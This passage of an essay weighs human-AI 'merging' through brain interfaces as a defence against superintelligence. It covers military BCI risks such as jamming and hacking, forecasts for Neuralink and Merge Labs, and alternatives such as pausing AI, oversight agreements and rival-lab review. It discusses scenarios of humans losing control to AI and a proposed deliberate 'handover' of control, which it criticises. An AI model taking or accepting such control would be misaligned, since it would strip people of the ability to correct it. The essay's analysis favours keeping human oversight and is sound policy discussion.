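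GAO, the US government's audit office, describes a similar risk in medicine, where a device that misread a patient's brain signals might indicate consent the patient never meant to give. Engineers could reduce the risk by having the soldier confirm the order with a second mental command, but confirming could easily use up the tenth of a second the interface had saved.

A more promising idea is to use the fast signal only for stopping. If a drone broke off its attack whenever the interface detected alarm in its operator, a misreading would usually lead to nothing worse than a missed target. This wouldn't suit every weapon, because a ship that stopped defending itself by mistake might be sunk.

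An enemy could also attack the link. BCIs detect very weak electrical signals, and Binnendijk and colleagues warn that an opponent such as Russia might jam them. A shielded helmet could help, but it would be heavier and might limit the soldier's vision. GAO adds that a cyberattack could expose a user's brain data or interfere with the device. In the worst case RAND considered, a hacker who reached the part of the brain that controls movement could make a soldier fire on friendly troops, though this would be very hard with today's technology.

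Defenders of neural interfaces can fairly reply that armies still use radios and computers even though enemies jam and hack them. Soldiers could also carry ordinary radios as a backup. But a weapon that depends on a person's approval needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. If it stops, the enemy can disable it by jamming. If it carries on, it must be able to fight without the human, and its owners may question whether they need the link.

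### Who is responsible for the shot?

Soldiers must refuse illegal orders. Binnendijk and colleagues ask whether this would be harder if the order came through a brain implant. They also cite a National Academy of Sciences report noting that electrical disruption of one brain region may weaken soldiers' inhibitions about immoral acts. If a soldier with such a device killed prisoners, a court would have to divide the blame among the soldier, the commander and whoever designed or adjusted the device. Emanuel and colleagues ask whether a soldier might plead "my implant made me do it" after firing on friendly troops because of faulty data from the implant.

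An interface might instead make responsibility clearer, because it could record every command and exactly when the soldier gave it. Investigators rarely have such a good record of a battle. But the record would contain the software's interpretation of the brain signals, which might differ from what the soldier intended. The soldier's memory might not show what he or she intended either, since the paralysed man in the hand-movement experiment sometimes felt responsible for movements he hadn't intended.

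Another danger arises if the human has only a fraction of a second to approve each shot, which is too little time for anyone to judge the target. An army could still truthfully report that a person had authorised every attack, but that person's main role would be to take the blame when one went wrong.

### Can a soldier refuse?

Soldiers can't consent to an implant as freely as civilians, because their commanders control their work, their promotion and much of their daily lives. Binnendijk and colleagues report that some ethicists consider even non-invasive brain stimulation inappropriate for the military at present, partly for this reason and partly because nobody knows the long-term risks. Emanuel and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the military could ever compel someone to accept an enhancement that had passed the research stage.

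Armies already order soldiers to accept vaccines and to risk their lives. A compulsory headset would differ from a vaccine because it could let a commander monitor a soldier's emotions, and researchers in 2019 didn't know whether doctors could fully reverse the effects of a brain implant. Many soldiers might still volunteer to use these devices. According to Emanuel and colleagues, special operations troops tend to seek any advantage over an enemy, even from products not fully shown to be safe.

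When a soldier leaves the military, the Pentagon might deactivate an implant that could control weapons. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that some veterans could then feel inferior or depressed. Someone who volunteered at 22 would have to anticipate how losing the ability would feel at 40.

Binnendijk and colleagues suggest giving soldiers a way to object outside the chain of command. This would protect them more from bad orders than from competition with other soldiers. A pilot who turned down an implant might keep her rank but lose her place in the squadron to someone who accepted one.

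### Faster control and better oversight

None of these programmes has published evidence that a brain interface helps people oversee weapons at machine speed. They have mostly demonstrated control, such as steering a simulated aircraft or a group of drones.

In the closest result in the RAND report, researchers used EEG to detect a person's brain response when a robot made a mistake, and the robot corrected itself without waiting for a typed command. This is a form of oversight, because the correction depended on the person noticing the error. But the robot was choosing between two simple options at a pace the person could follow. An officer watching a hundred drones might not notice a mistake, and then there would be no brain response to the error for the EEG to detect.

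Researchers could test the military argument more directly. They could give three groups of officers the same simulated missile attacks, with a few airliners mixed in, and gradually make the attacks faster. One group would approve each shot with a button, another would use a brain interface, and the third would set limits beforehand and let the weapon act within them. To support the argument, the group using the interface would have to shoot down fewer airliners than either of the others without letting more missiles through.

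## Is merging inevitable, or a defence that people must choose?

If a test like that went badly, an army could decide not to buy neural interfaces. Advocates of merging often write as though humanity had no such choice, because science will join people to machines regardless. Yet they also urge people to speed up the merger to avert a disaster.

Altman's 2017 essay describes merging both as inevitable and as a defence that people must choose. He argued that people and AI were already changing each other and that this "probably cannot be stopped". He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive. But he ended by asking the world to take the merge more seriously and start coordinating, which is an odd request if the merge will happen anyway.

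Musk treats AI as unstoppable, but not the merge. When he told Urban that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of a merged interface, he was worried that the interface might come too late. Core Memory describes plenty of others in Silicon Valley who celebrate the merge and want to "fast forward" it.

### A forecast and a defence need different evidence

Someone who calls merging inevitable is making a forecast, so they have to show that nothing is likely to prevent it, but not that it would do any good. Someone who calls merging a defence has to show that it would work better than the other defences people could spend their time and money on.

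Suppose a town expects a flood, and an engineer wants the council to build a wall. The engineer has to show that the wall would be better than dredging the river or moving the houses. Saying that somebody is bound to build a wall eventually wouldn't help, because the council could then save its money and wait.

Altman contradicts himself less than he seems to. He considers the three technologies unstoppable, along with the influence that people and AI have on each other. But he doesn't consider a successful merge inevitable, since he thinks people might instead fade into a side branch of evolution. People can have good reasons to campaign over something that is certain to happen, as they do before a scheduled election.

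In early 2024, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, made the most coherent case of this kind. He was certain that brain-reading technology would reach ordinary consumers, but not when. But he expected people to merge to different degrees, through countless separate decisions, and he hoped they would do so in many different ways. He also wanted them to be free to refuse. He doubted that markets alone would allow this, so he thought governments would probably have to protect those who refused.

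On this view, people and machines will become more closely linked, but people can still influence how, when and on whose terms. Musk's companies fit this view too. In Wait But Why, Urban compares humanity to a dog that ignores pleading but responds to treats, and the treat is a profitable new industry. Carmakers would probably have switched to electric cars without Tesla, but Musk hoped to make them switch sooner. He started Neuralink to speed up brain interfaces in the same way.

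This version is consistent, but it promises much less than Musk did. Ball suggests that noise-cancelling earphones, which change what their wearer hears, may already be neural interfaces of a kind. He mostly has wearable devices in mind, and he allows that a breakthrough in the design of ordinary software might be enough. People will quite likely use more technology of this sort, but it doesn't follow that they will get a link close enough for a person and a superintelligence to act as one.

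Altman's reason for thinking the technologies inevitable, that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows, is also weaker than it sounds. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but no one has been confirmed to have cloned a person. Airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound in 2003 because it cost too much. Altman could reply that both will happen eventually, and he may be right. But a defence against superintelligence has to be ready at about the time superintelligence arrives, so an interface that is certain to exist by 2150 would not help people who lost control in 2036.

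### Musk's forecast nine years later

In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use an implant in about 8 to 10 years, or around 2025 to 2027.

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial of its brain implant, the late-stage study a company uses to show regulators that a device is safe and effective. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. Neuralink counts more than 30 participants in its work so far, but it didn't say how many people the new trial would include or how long it would run. The FDA hasn't approved the implant itself, and even a successful trial wouldn't automatically allow Neuralink to sell it.

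For Musk's forecast to come true, Neuralink would have to recruit for this trial, finish it and win approval for patients. It would then have to persuade regulators to allow brain surgery on people who don't medically need it, all by the end of 2027. That is extremely unlikely. Missing by a few years matters more here than in most medical forecasts because Musk wants the implant to arrive before AI gets too far ahead.

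In 2017 Altman wrote that the merge would probably happen sooner than most people thought. His company, Merge Labs, has not promised that it will happen soon. OpenAI calls Merge Labs' mission "long-term", and Merge Labs co-founder Blania expects the work to take many years. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet* cites a report that the company plans to begin with medical uses and move on to consumers later, but gives no dates.

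Forecasts for devices that need no surgery are more optimistic. In August 2026, Bashkansky, who has joined a start-up building such a device, predicted that people would mainly talk to their AIs by thought in "a couple years". Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, forecast in November that non-invasive interfaces would become part of daily life by the end of the decade, according to Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026). He doubts that many healthy people would accept brain surgery just to use a computer faster. He described no Amazon product or investment.

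The table puts these forecasts beside Musk's latest ones about AI and the much longer estimate that Ramez Naam gave Urban.

| Event | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people can use an implant | Musk, 2017 | 2025–2027 |
| People start installing interfaces for reasons other than disability | Naam, 2017 | Perhaps not until about 2067 |
| People talk to AI mainly by thought, using a wearable device | Bashkansky, 2026 | About 2028 |
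| Non-invasive interfaces are part of daily life | Vogels, 2026 | By about 2030 |
| AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | Musk, 2026 | About 2031 |
| Humans are probably no longer in control | Musk, 2026 | 2036 |

If these forecasts are roughly right, headbands could arrive before superintelligence. But Vogels expects the first ones to turn deliberate intentions into actions, which a keyboard already does. Musk told Urban that a weak link to AI was close to pointless. So the devices most likely to arrive in time are also the least like the merger Musk wanted.

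Brain interfaces have also been improving much more slowly than AI. The number of neurons scientists can record at once has doubled roughly every seven years, an observation known as "Stevenson's Law". Urban says that experts disagree about the timeline largely because nobody knows whether the law will hold. METR has found that the length of task an AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 21 times in seven years, becoming about two million times as long. Numbers of neurons and lengths of tasks aren't directly comparable, and either trend could change. Merge Labs hopes to improve faster than Stevenson's Law predicts by using ultrasound instead of electrodes, but it would need an enormous improvement just to stop the gap from widening.

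### What happens if Pugnet's window closes first?

Pugnet describes the deadline most explicitly. He writes that humanity and AI are "about to enter Phase Lock", so he too regards some kind of integration as certain. He thinks people can still decide its terms, but only during a brief "Phase Lock Window" that ends when AI becomes too powerful to steer. After that, he writes, people will permanently lose any say in the future.

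If humans lose control of AI before brain interfaces are ready, getting implants later won't restore it. The AI might still allow or even encourage implants, but it would decide what they did. Merging at that point could give the AI more control over people without giving them any control over the AI.

The deadline is therefore a reason to slow AI down as well as to speed up work on interfaces. Suppose the window will close in 6 years and a good enough interface is 20 years away. If engineers worked twice as fast, they would finish in 10 years, which is 4 years too late. Merging could then work only if somebody also delayed the AI by 4 years. If nobody could speed up the engineers, the delay would have to be 14 years.

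Pugnet expects outside control of AI to last for the next few years. Anyone who accepts his argument should want it to last as long as possible, even if they think only integration can work in the end. They should also want researchers to improve it, because nobody knows exactly when it will stop working, and people might not notice when it does.

Legislatures could set some of the terms of merging before the hardware is ready, by passing laws now on who may own and update implants. These laws would do little against a superintelligence that ignored them, but they would at least stop a few companies from setting the terms while people were still in charge.

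### What could people do instead?

The most direct alternative is not to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Steve Wozniak, who ten years earlier had found the idea of being a robot's pet comforting, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

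Musk once held a similar view. In 2015, when Urban remarked that building something smarter than yourself seemed like a basic Darwinian error, Musk replied, "We're gonna win the Darwin Award, collectively" (a joke prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool through stupidity). He now doubts that a ban could work. According to a condensed transcript of his July 2026 interview on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, he argued that if some developers paused, others would carry on.

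Enforcement is a serious problem. In Hyperdimensional, Ball sets out three ways to impose a hard limit: governments could police the spread of software everywhere, by force if necessary, put all AI data centres under a global institution, or destroy them. Ball found all three alarming, although controlling data centres would intrude on far fewer people than policing software. The *Statement* doesn't say how governments would enforce a ban, so its supporters still have to show that one could work.

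Altman is in a weak position to call a ban on superintelligence hopeless, because he also asks for worldwide coordination. If governments can agree on how billions of people should merge with AI, they may be able to agree not to build it yet. He could answer that people cooperate more readily when they each gain something, and that a ban requires everyone to give something up. That is a fair point about wealthy AI companies, but less so about a government that fears losing control of its country to a machine.

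Slowing AI development is a more modest goal than stopping it. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes an open letter from Bengio asking workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. The letter is part of a wider effort to give more time to regulators and to researchers trying to design AI that is safe from the start. Extra time would also help Neuralink and Merge Labs. Musk's remark that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of the interface is, if anything, an argument for delay.

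Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published his appeal, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on November 30, 2026. In it, Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of this involves brain interfaces, but countries that signed an agreement to keep humans in control would still need a method for controlling a system far cleverer than their engineers.

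One possible alternative to merging is to build an aligned AI that remains separate from people. Researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably for a superintelligence. A merged pair would need an aligned AI too, so merging could at most supplement alignment research. For example, if an AI was mostly but not perfectly aligned, a brain-computer interface might let its user notice a mistake and stop it sooner. Advocates of merging would have to show that the interface did this better than a second AI checking the first, or than a person with a screen and more time.

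The last alternative is to give up control deliberately. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco call this "handover". Humanity would survive in comfort, but an AI would decide where civilisation went. Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

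Handing control to an AI requires more confidence in its alignment than any of the other options. If an AI is 99% right about what people want, they can correct the remaining 1% as long as they keep control, but after a handover they can correct it only if the AI lets them. A pause is much easier to undo, because governments can end it whenever they like. An implant is somewhere in between, because removing it is possible but difficult. When forecasts disagree by decades, there is good reason to try the reversible options first.

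Handover also gives people no more say than Musk's house cats have, so it abandons what advocates of merging set out to protect.

### How Musk's answer has changed

Musk ended his warning to Urban about becoming a house cat with a seldom-quoted remark: "A house cat’s a good outcome, by the way." So even in 2017, he considered merging the best outcome but could imagine much worse ones than being a pet.

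By July 2026 he expected humans to lose control. The Economist reports that he can go from exhilaration to terror about AI in a single day, but has chosen to be optimistic. He wants governments to send people cheques once robots and AI do most of the work. The magazine says this optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies build robots and AI. In the condensed transcript, he tells Zanny Minton Beddoes that he would board a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding. That figure is the upper end of his estimate of the risk that AI will wipe people out.

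Musk's immediate remedy in that interview was for rival AI companies to inspect each other's work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and each would give its competitors a week or two to examine a new model before release. Governments would step in only if a company failed to fix a problem that a rival had reported. He wanted this to begin immediately and to include Chinese companies.

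The Economist's article, the Fortune report by Quiroz-Gutierrez and the condensed transcript don't mention merging or Neuralink. Musk may have raised the subject elsewhere in the 90-minute interview, and he hasn't abandoned Neuralink. But in 2016 and 2017, merging was his main answer to how humans could keep their influence. In these accounts of the 2026 interview, he says they will probably lose it and proposes a safety check that could catch a dangerous model but wouldn't keep humans in charge in the long run.

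Musk's description of success also seems to have changed. Teslo quotes him as calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Altman, who also used the phrase "biological bootloader" in 2017, wanted merging to avoid a similar outcome.

Teslo found a similar mood among other people in the industry. Someone building AI at one of the big companies told her that he didn't want humanity to lose power permanently, but couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed. He added that it was still much better than everyone dying. She had been in San Francisco for only three weeks and already thought this attitude was common. Many of the people she met put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and some expected AI to start improving itself within months.

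These are one writer's impressions of a small and unusual group, and Teslo herself points out that people who work on a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society. The group she describes has largely accepted the decline of the human species and hopes that the AI will be kind. Ball, by contrast, wrote in early 2024 that he had no idea whether brain technology would let people keep pace with AI, but that they might well lose their primacy if they didn't try. He said he would rather face that challenge than work out how to manage the species' decline.

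### Can a forecast of a race help to start one?

Saying that nobody can stop superintelligence may make it harder to stop. The architects Anna and Ben each did best by merging, whatever the other did, but AI companies may be in a different position. Some might prefer to stop if they were confident that their rivals would stop too. Each company's choice would then depend on what it expects the others to do.

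Suppose five companies are building superintelligence, and each will stop only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all four of its rivals will. If a company gives each rival a 95% chance of stopping, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all four stop is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

and the company stops. If its estimate for each rival falls to 70%, the chance is

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

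and it carries on. All five companies would still prefer to stop, and none of them has become greedier or more reckless. They have only become more pessimistic about each other, which is what might happen if respected people kept telling them that the race was unstoppable.

After giving up on warnings, Musk helped to develop AI through OpenAI, partly because he believed others would build it anyway. By his own account, OpenAI sped the technology up. Somebody else might have founded a similar company, so his pessimism may not have made much difference overall. The man who told Teslo that "we cannot stop at this point" was also helping to build AI. He couldn't stop it by resigning on his own, but Bengio's letter is an attempt to persuade enough people like him to leave together.

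Forecasts about brain interfaces can reinforce themselves too. Inside BCI lists fundraising by Merge Labs and Chinese companies among Vogels's evidence that such devices will soon be common. This is reasonable evidence, because well-funded companies are more likely to succeed. But investors also fund these companies because they have heard that the devices will soon be common.

Not every alarming forecast has this effect. Burnham's warning that a tipping point might be near was meant to persuade governments to act before it arrived. A doctor who tells a patient that he will have a heart attack unless he stops smoking isn't encouraging the heart attack. The danger comes from forecasts that don't say how the outcome could be avoided. It may be true that nobody can stop superintelligence, and people who believe that shouldn't have to hide it. But they should have strong evidence, because their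 listeners may give up on stopping it while that is still possible.

Advocates of merging have a particular reason to avoid calling the AI race unstoppable. If such talk makes everyone hurry, AI will probably speed up more than brain interfaces will, leaving even less time to develop the interfaces. A company that believes it is in a race can order more chips and start training a larger model within months. Neuralink can't speed up a trial in ALS patients nearly as much, because doctors have to wait and see how the patients do.
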